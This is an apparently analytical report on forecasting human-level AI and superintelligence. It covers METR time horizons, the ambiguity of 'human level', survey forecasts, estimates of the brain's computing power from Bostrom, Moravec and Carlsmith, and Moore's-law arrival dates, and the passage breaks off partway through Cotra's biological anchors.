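The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't show how much an agent's results can vary between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

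To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail regularly. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best systems were close to the limit of its tasks, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Errors in the human times matter more near that limit. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the measured horizon is ten hours, the true one could be anywhere from four to ten.

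The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a human working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but a working week would be well beyond the old 16-hour limit.

An agent with a one-week horizon is still far from superintelligence, because it succeeds about half the time on tasks that a skilled person can do in a week. The people timed on these tasks are new to each one, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

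METR designs its original tasks to be self-contained and checkable by computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the benchmark badly misleading. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he finds that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is widening. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people assess their work as a whole. Both measures can be accurate if they describe different kinds of work, but a forecaster who extrapolates the benchmark to research in general has to assume that progress on checkable tasks will carry over.

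### Why a single threshold is hard to apply

These results show that current AI has uneven abilities, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". A single score can hide this. A system that scores 100% in nine fields and zero in the tenth averages 90%, but it performs well in "practically every field" only if the tenth is an acceptable exception. If that field is long-term memory, the weakness might also prevent the system from completing long projects in the other nine.

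Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) divided human cognition into ten areas and gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that both models' scores varied widely across areas, with critical deficits in long-term memory. The higher total shows progress, but a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to doing everything a person can do. The weakest areas may also take the longest to improve.

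Tests also become less informative as AI approaches or passes human level. If experts write an exam's answer key, a system that matches every answer gets full marks, and a better system can't score higher. It might lose marks where it is right and the experts are wrong. Time horizons also depend on people, because a task that nobody can complete has no human completion time. Similarly, research reviewers may not recognise a good idea that they don't understand. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

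Some tests avoid the ceiling because they measure a result. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, so an AI could score higher than every human persuader. Chess matches and machine-checked proofs work the same way. But most of these tests are in fields where success is easy to define, which is also where AI has improved most. Researchers who measure superhuman ability only in those fields may overestimate how general it is.

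### Which humans, with which tools, on which tasks

A more basic objection is that "human level" has no definite meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out that people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no agreed set of tasks for comparing people with machines, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed allowance of time or computing power. Even a representative person's abilities would suit a particular environment and would not be general in any formal sense. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of performance and the resources allowed.

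The persuasion experiments show how much these choices can matter. The AI led random online workers by 8.2 points but elite debaters by only 4.6, and the limit on speed and length removed its lead over coached debaters. A report that AI is "superhuman at persuasion" should therefore mention the conditions as well as the opponents.

Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as an AGI. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail 5% of tasks, and a system fails exactly 5%. If the mix shifts slightly toward the tasks it fails, the system no longer qualifies, even though it hasn't changed.

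One reply is that the exact line matters little if a system is far enough past it. In the same example, a system that fails on only 0.1% of tasks would keep its status unless more than 4.9% of the task mix moved to tasks it fails. Genewein and colleagues compare a machine with large groups of experts. If a machine met that standard, it would hardly matter whether "human level" meant a typical adult or a Nobel laureate.

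This reply is convincing for a system that is far ahead almost everywhere, but it doesn't help much with the systems of 2026. A very large lead in one field can't make up for failure in another when the definition requires success in both. Whether these systems meet the definition depends heavily on which tasks someone includes and how they weight them. A lead also has to hold when conditions change, and the AI's lead in persuasion did not.

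### What the forecasts predict

The same choices affect forecasts, because each forecaster has to decide which event to predict a date for. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, since the majority of professions may not employ the majority of workers.

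Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, later ran larger surveys of AI researchers and also used the name HLMI. According to Sarma and colleagues, HLMI in these surveys meant machines that outperform humans at every task. Elsewhere, their report, which they checked after language models drafted it, mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to the same forecast, an easy error when both definitions share a name.

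The survey dates in the table are medians for when the event becomes 50% likely. The date for Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many users, is the median of its community forecast. The figures for AI Impacts and Metaculus come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
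| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by criteria easier than many definitions | About 2033 |

The 69-year gap between the two dates from 2023 is the clearest sign that wording matters, because both come from the same survey. The events sound similar, since machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make it a later event. They also cite the gap as an example of a framing effect, in which people answer similar questions differently, and report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. If framing explains most of the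 gap, neither date deserves much confidence.

The 14-year gap between the Metaculus date and the 2047 survey date is harder to interpret. Metaculus uses an easier target because it needs criteria that someone can eventually check, and this probably makes its date earlier. But its forecasters are different people from those surveyed, and they answered more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI. The survey's median date was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, so a gap of this size could arise without any difference in wording.

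Forecast dates also depend on who answers. All four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey answered the same question, but participants at AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The choice of average made a larger difference. The median for all respondents was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave extremely late dates.

Experts also disagree when the event is precisely defined. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each solution, so there is little doubt about what would count. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. Better definitions would remove some of the spread in AI forecasts but would not eliminate it.

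Some forecasts with very different dates are compatible because they predict different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system with a capability, its widespread use, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software can spread much faster than electric motors, so the delay for AI may be shorter.

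None of the dates in the table is for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Equalling a typical person in most professions is far below his standard, and a system could outperform people at every task without the large margin he requires. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a target of AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. This target covers about as many fields as Bostrom's definition, but a system could meet it by only equalling those professionals.

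Müller and Bostrom did ask separately about superintelligence, described as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Assuming that HLMI had arrived, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Someone who held both median views would give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and therefore at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070 (75% of 50%). The most-cited researchers were more cautious, giving a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, which implies at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080.

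## Estimates of the human brain's computing power

To predict when AI will reach human-level intelligence, the hardware argument needs an estimate of the computing power required. The human brain is the only known example of that intelligence, so researchers have estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match it. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43, mainly because the researchers were estimating different things. All the estimates are for one ordinary brain, so they are thresholds for human-level AI, not superintelligence.

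### Counting the brain's signals

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by brief electrical pulses known as spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to others at junctions called synapses. For his upper estimate, Bostrom counted these signals:

10^11 neurons × 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He rounded this to 10^17 ops. The product is in bits per second, so he was counting each bit as one operation, which he didn't justify. If a computer could handle each signal in one operation, the total would be 5 × 10^16 ops.

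Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed newer evidence on these factors for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy:

- The number of neurons is the firmest of the four. A 2009 study counted about 86 billion.
- Bostrom's 5,000 synapses per neuron is well within the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000.
- The figure of 100 signals per second assumes that every synapse is busy all the time. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but recordings usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1.
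- Five bits can distinguish 32 different strengths of signal. One study found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse, though other estimates are one bit or less.

The brain's energy use is the best evidence against Bostrom's firing rate of 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith cites a 2003 analysis by Peter Lennie, who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing Bostrom's rate with Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1, and changing nothing else, lowers the product to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

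Bostrom also considered whether his estimate was too low. A rate of 100 signals per second corresponds to a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, but whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Simulating it in steps of 1 millisecond would raise the estimate tenfold. He kept the original figure because he suspected his other values were too high. He also thought the true requirement could be far lower because the brain is redundant, in that large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

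### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could already reproduce. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement in an image. His calculation has three steps:

1. About a million fibres carry signals from the retina to the brain, each reporting on one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
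2. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate works only if the vision programs do everything useful that the retina does. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each optic nerve fibre. According to Carlsmith, some recent neural-network models of individual neurons, including retinal ones, use between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, though they may be more elaborate than necessary. Carlsmith also lists a much simpler model whose predictions had an 80% correlation with the responses of retinal cells to a film. The cells' own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85–90%, so a better model could have improved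 the predictions only slightly.

Moravec's estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per unit of volume as the retina. Anders Sandberg questioned this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which also includes a commentary by the economist Robin Hanson. The retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second. Although he wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small, this range implies that it is too large. A separate calculation, based on signals between small columns of cortical neurons, gave him 10^16.

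Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build either two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy. He admitted that the retina might be unusual. Vision is important and the retina has to be thin, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there, which would make his estimate too low. Bostrom thought an overestimate more likely, because edge detection is a simpler task than abstract thought and evolution has probably optimised it further.

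Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth might also have seemed reasonable.

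Estimates based on other brain functions are more useful. Bostrom reported in 2005 that a similar calculation for the early stages of hearing also gave 10^14. Carlsmith cites a 2019 estimate by Eric Drexler, who compared the brain with AI systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match it. Drexler's estimate makes the range more credible because translation is very different from edge detection, but the result depends on how much of the brain someone assigns to each task.

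Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but his figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom pointed out that if researchers can learn to write such programs only by first building a whole artificial brain, the first human-level AI will need enough hardware to simulate neurons individually, and Moravec's lower figure will apply only to later ones.

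### Simulating cells and molecules

An upload, such as the one in Bostrom's 2005 postscript, is also called a whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe eleven levels of detail for an emulation. For most levels, they estimate the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and by the number of updates per second. The table gives their estimates for five levels.

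| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small sections of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations in each section | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

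These figures are rough even for this subject. Carlsmith noticed that the level 4 entry doesn't match its inputs, since 10^15 connections, with 10 operations each and 1,000 updates per second, come to 10^19 operations per second.

The right level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who emulates an old computer can copy its logic and ignore the currents in its wires, because small variations in current don't change the result. The brain may have a similar cut-off, below which details stop affecting its overall behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such cut-off. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts expected the cut-off to be somewhere from level 4 to level 6, a range of seven orders of magnitude in computing power. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably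 more optimistic about it than most neuroscientists.

Bostrom's highest estimate comes from Blue Brain, a project that IBM and a Swiss university launched in 2005. It aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But the project's figures give 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 2 × 10^20 for the 10^11 neurons in his original estimate. His result would be right for a brain with a tenth as many neurons, and he didn't explain the difference.

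A successful simulation of the brain would show that the computing power it used is enough, but not that a computer needs that much, because neuroscientists often include details for their own sake. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, has given figures of 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain and 4 × 10^29 for one that includes its molecules.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making an estimate.

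Carlsmith's first method, which he trusts most, is to add up the operations needed to model how neurons signal and learn. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal in case the details this model leaves out matter, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

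The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. A simple method takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 for the whole brain. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million per neuron, or 10^17 in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range, though a more detailed model could exceed it.

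Carlsmith's second method is Moravec's, which scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. He gives it less weight because nobody knows how well the retina or the visual cortex represents the rest of the brain.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this is enough for at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing power than the limits this method gives. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because a computer might need more steps than the brain does to get the same result.

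The last method estimates the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information between its parts. AI Impacts used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers to convert this speed into an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this approach in detail.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thought it less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These figures differ by a factor of a million, which reflects how little neuroscientists agree on. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. Some of the underlying work may also change, as a group at Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, plans to publish a substantially revised version of the 2008 roadmap.

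### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job by any efficient method. The emulation figures are for programs that also copy the brain's cells or molecules. Bostrom's 10^17 is a count of signals, and converting it to computing power requires an assumption about how many operations each signal needs.

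Even two simulations of the same synapses can require very different amounts of computation. A simulation that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives processes 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, while one that updates every synapse each millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, most of them for synapses that have received no spike since the last update.

The hardware argument needs an estimate of the first kind, because superintelligence is defined by what a system can do. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a better design could use fewer. Similarly, a brain-based estimate can show that some amount of computing power is sufficient without showing that it is necessary. The emulation figures matter for predicting the date mainly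 if researchers can get the program only by copying a brain.

### Are operations the right measure?

Sandberg objected that instructions per second depend on the test program and the type of processor. Moravec replied that the standard tests usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is negligible here.

A more serious objection is that the brain doesn't carry out instructions at all. Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than one instruction per second, although a computer would need 10^14 instructions per second to imitate that person. Carlsmith answers that the estimates describe the computer, and he doesn't claim that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. This keeps the comparison valid, but it means that the brain has no single number of operations to discover, because the computing power required depends on how good the program is.

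A computer simulating the brain must also store enough information and move it quickly enough. Bostrom argued that memory would not be the bottleneck. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, whereas a synapse handles 100 signals per second and probably stores about one byte. A computer fast enough to simulate the brain would therefore have memory to spare. But this argument uses the same inflated firing rate. If each synapse handled one signal per second and each signal took one operation, 5 × 10^14 synapses would need 5 × 10^14 operations per second and 500 terabytes of memory. A computer just fast enough for the simulation would then have no memory to spare, and at lower firing rates it would have too little.

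Bostrom's second reply was that a program able to replace whole groups of neurons would also need less memory. For detailed emulations, speed is clearly the harder requirement. Between levels 4 and 5 in the table, memory rises by a quarter while the number of operations rises 10,000-fold.

Slow communication between processors can limit a computer's useful speed. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, which had 4,096 small processors. Delays in passing data between them limited it to about 40 million useful instructions per second, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to use all its arithmetic units, so his figures can't show that any particular machine could match a brain.

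### The missing program

A computer as powerful as the brain would still need the right software. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, his former student Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The worm *C. elegans* illustrates the problem. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take less than 10^9 FLOP/s, a trivial amount for a modern computer. Yet by 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

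Moravec argued that hardware was holding AI back. Programs for reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles had improved as researchers got faster computers. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power, and had worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Faster computers might not help with those problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly better machines.

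Bostrom gave a reason to think the program might be fairly simple. The cortex looks much the same throughout, and one region can often take over another's work. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area learned to respond to visual features. The human genome, as Moravec noted, contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify every connection in the brain. These findings suggest that the brain acquires most of its detailed organisation by learning. If so, programmers need a good learning method and a suitable initial structure, and can leave the rest to training.

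However, an estimate of the brain's speed covers only running a finished program, not training it. Carlsmith describes an image-recognition system that took about a billion times as many operations to train as it needs to classify one image.

### What an error does to the date

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a tenfold error in the required computing power, or 3.3 doublings, would move the date by only about five years, and concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary. But many of the disagreements are much larger than tenfold:

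| Change in the estimate | Doublings | Delay at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| From Moravec's 10^14 to Bostrom's 10^17 | 10 | 20 years |
| From Carlsmith's 10^15 to his 10^21 | 20 | 40 years |
| From emulation level 4 to level 6 | 23 | 46 years |

Computers have already passed some of these estimates, but if hardware stopped improving, they might never reach others. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. Reaching Bostrom's Blue Brain figure with the same technology would take about fifty such machines.

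## How Moore's law is turned into an arrival date

Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. He calculated when its successors would reach two estimates of the brain's computing power, Moravec's 10^14 and his own 10^17. Reaching Moravec's estimate takes a 67-fold increase, or 6.1 doublings, and reaching his own takes a 67,000-fold increase, or 16 doublings.

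Bostrom took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every 18 months, though he thought the latest data pointed to 12. The table gives the year for both doubling times and for the 24 months that Moore forecast in 1975. Its last row uses 2.5 × 10^17, the product that Bostrom rounded to 10^17.

| Threshold (ops) | Doublings | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | Bostrom's printed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
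| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2032 | – |

Bostrom's upper range is one or two years later than a threshold of 10^17 implies. It matches the last row of the table, so he probably used the unrounded figure. His date of 2008 is also a year later than the arithmetic gives, perhaps because he rounded up. These differences matter much less than the choice of doubling time.

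These dates are for the world's best supercomputer, whose owners would probably want it for other work. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get equally powerful machines. Ten years after 2024 is 2034, roughly the end of the "first third" of the century, the period his case for superhuman AI covers.

### How far Bostrom trusted the trend

Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012. Speeds might keep doubling after that, but nobody could use the law to argue that they would. A forecaster would have to ask what is physically possible, which would show what people could build but not when they would build it.

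Fifteen years of growth is too little to reach Bostrom's upper threshold of 10^17 ops. Starting from the 1997 machine, it gives 1.5 × 10^15 ops if speed doubles every 18 months, and 5 × 10^16 if it doubles every 12. The part of the trend that he considered reliable therefore supports only his lower threshold, and the years 2015 to 2024 all fall after that period. In his conclusion, however, he wrote that there was no direct reason to expect the law to fail after fifteen years.

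Bostrom was sure that Moore's law would fail eventually, because even a civilisation spreading through space at close to the speed of light could expand its resources only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth. He also expected the silicon technology of the 1990s to reach its physical limit in about 2007. But he pointed out that the trend had already continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and that engineers were working on several possible successors, including finer lithography, stacked layers of circuits and new materials. Money was another possible limit. A modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, the industry spent $20–30 billion a year on research, and Bostrom thought this funding would level off sooner or later.

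### His other premises

Fast enough hardware leads to superintelligence only if several other things are also true. Bostrom's main additional assumption was that researchers could work out the software by studying the brain. They would then connect the program to cameras and microphones and let it learn as a child does. He suspected that the brain uses only two or three basic learning rules. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He based this on the field's progress, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and had come a long way by 1997.

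He also argued that AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s because researchers had been working with about 10^6 ops, comparable to an insect's brain, and had got roughly insect-level intelligence. On this view, the failure of early AI is weak evidence about what would happen on machines 100 million times as fast.

The prediction also depended on people wanting the result. Bostrom expected profit and military competition to drive development at least as far as human level. He thought strong political opposition might arise near that point, but he doubted that opponents could agree on a ban and enforce it.

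Finally, he expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, because processors would get faster, AIs would help to build better AIs, and skills could be copied. Once one system had mastered a field, others could load its program or connection strengths and perform equally well without repeating the training.

Each step in an argument this long can be plausible even when the steps are unlikely to all be true. If four independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom clarified that he had made a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was also a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability below 50%.

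### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec used the same 10^14 figure and a similar trend, but got a later date because he asked when the hardware would be cheap. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of that figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

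The two forecasts are consistent. A fall in price from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or 14.3 doublings of price-performance. That takes about 14 years if price-performance doubles every 12 months and about 21 years if it doubles every 18. Adding these times to the dates in the table above, 2004 and 2007, gives a range of 2018 to 2028.

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec lists how they changed:

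| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Kind of machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

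His early essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* shows how optimistic the first of these forecasts were. It estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and suggested that machines would reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

Moravec pushed his dates back by more than forty years, mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a huge project, but also because he raised his estimate of the computing power required a hundredfold. His forecast from the late 1970s was accurate about the hardware, since the record machine of December 1997 had passed 10^12. That hardware didn't bring human-level AI, and by then Moravec no longer thought 10^12 was enough. He had reasons for each revision, such as better data on the retina, but a theory is hard to test if its threshold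 can rise as computers approach it.

Moravec also thought that growth was speeding up. By his figures, mechanical calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. Computing power at a given cost then rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and the trend on his graph appeared to lead to even shorter times. But the price-performance of GPUs, the chips that matter most to AI, has doubled only about every 1.7 to 2.5 years, depending on the measure.

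In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil relied mainly on accelerating growth to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, in 2045. Genewein and colleagues connect the term with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In theory, such a quantity becomes infinite after a finite time. Real systems normally reach a limit long before that, so forecasters can't use the formula to predict when the acceleration will end.

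### What happened to the hardware and the software

In a postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops by October 2005. This passed the lower threshold in his range but was only about a quarter of the speed he had reported five years earlier for the Blue Gene that IBM planned for about 2005. In 2020, Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the upper threshold of 10^17 even before that threshold is rounded. Supercomputers therefore passed 10^17 by 2020 at the latest, ahead of the 2022 date that an 18-month doubling time gives.

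The record speed doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005 and about every 17 months from 2005 to 2020. Both doubling times are within the 12 to 18 months that Bostrom assumed for hardware, and the trend lasted well past the fifteen years for which he trusted it.

Better chips account for only part of the increase in speed. The US government's 1997 order bought about 32,000 operations per second per dollar, while Fugaku, at about $1 billion, provided 400 million. Price-performance therefore rose about 12,500-fold in 23 years, doubling every 20 months, and the rest of the increase came from a budget more than ten times as large. This comparison covers only two machines and doesn't correct for inflation, but it suggests that Bostrom's hypothetical buyer with $100 million could have bought about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020, which is still short of 10^17.

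The software premise failed, at least as Bostrom stated it. Neuroscientists did not work out the brain's learning methods by 2012, and the AI systems of the 2020s are not copies of the brain. Most of them learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each connection in a network should change. Bostrom thought this method unpromising. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed more detailed feedback than most real tasks could supply. He preferred Hebbian learning, a more biologically realistic rule. Developers have since used backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections, and language models get their feedback from ordinary text by predicting the next word.

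Bostrom was closer to the truth in expecting general learning methods to succeed once computers were fast enough. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) describes how this happened in computer vision. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks, and in early 2021 a simpler system beat them because its developers had trained it with far more computing power. He now works at Google DeepMind and calls himself a convert to the view that computing power explains most progress in AI. He traces the idea to a 1976 essay in which Moravec blamed the field's disappointing progress on computers that were a million times too slow.

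Even so, useful software came long after the hardware. A computer with Moravec's 10^14 ops has existed since 2005, and more than twenty years later no AI system meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. One reason is that his calculation leaves out training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A computer running at 10^14 FLOP/s would have needed about 32 years to train it, and GPT-3 was far below human level in most respects.

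### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, addressed this gap by estimating the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is an easier target than superintelligence. The "anchors" are quantities from biology that she used to guess how much training TAI would need.

Her main calculation has four inputs:

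1. **Running the model.** Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold, because she judged AI designs to be less efficient. The result is 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", i.e. for each second's worth of human thought.
2. **The size of the model.** A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers it learns. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
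3. **The amount of training data.** Larger models need more examples, and Cotra used measurements from existing networks to estimate how the number grows with size.
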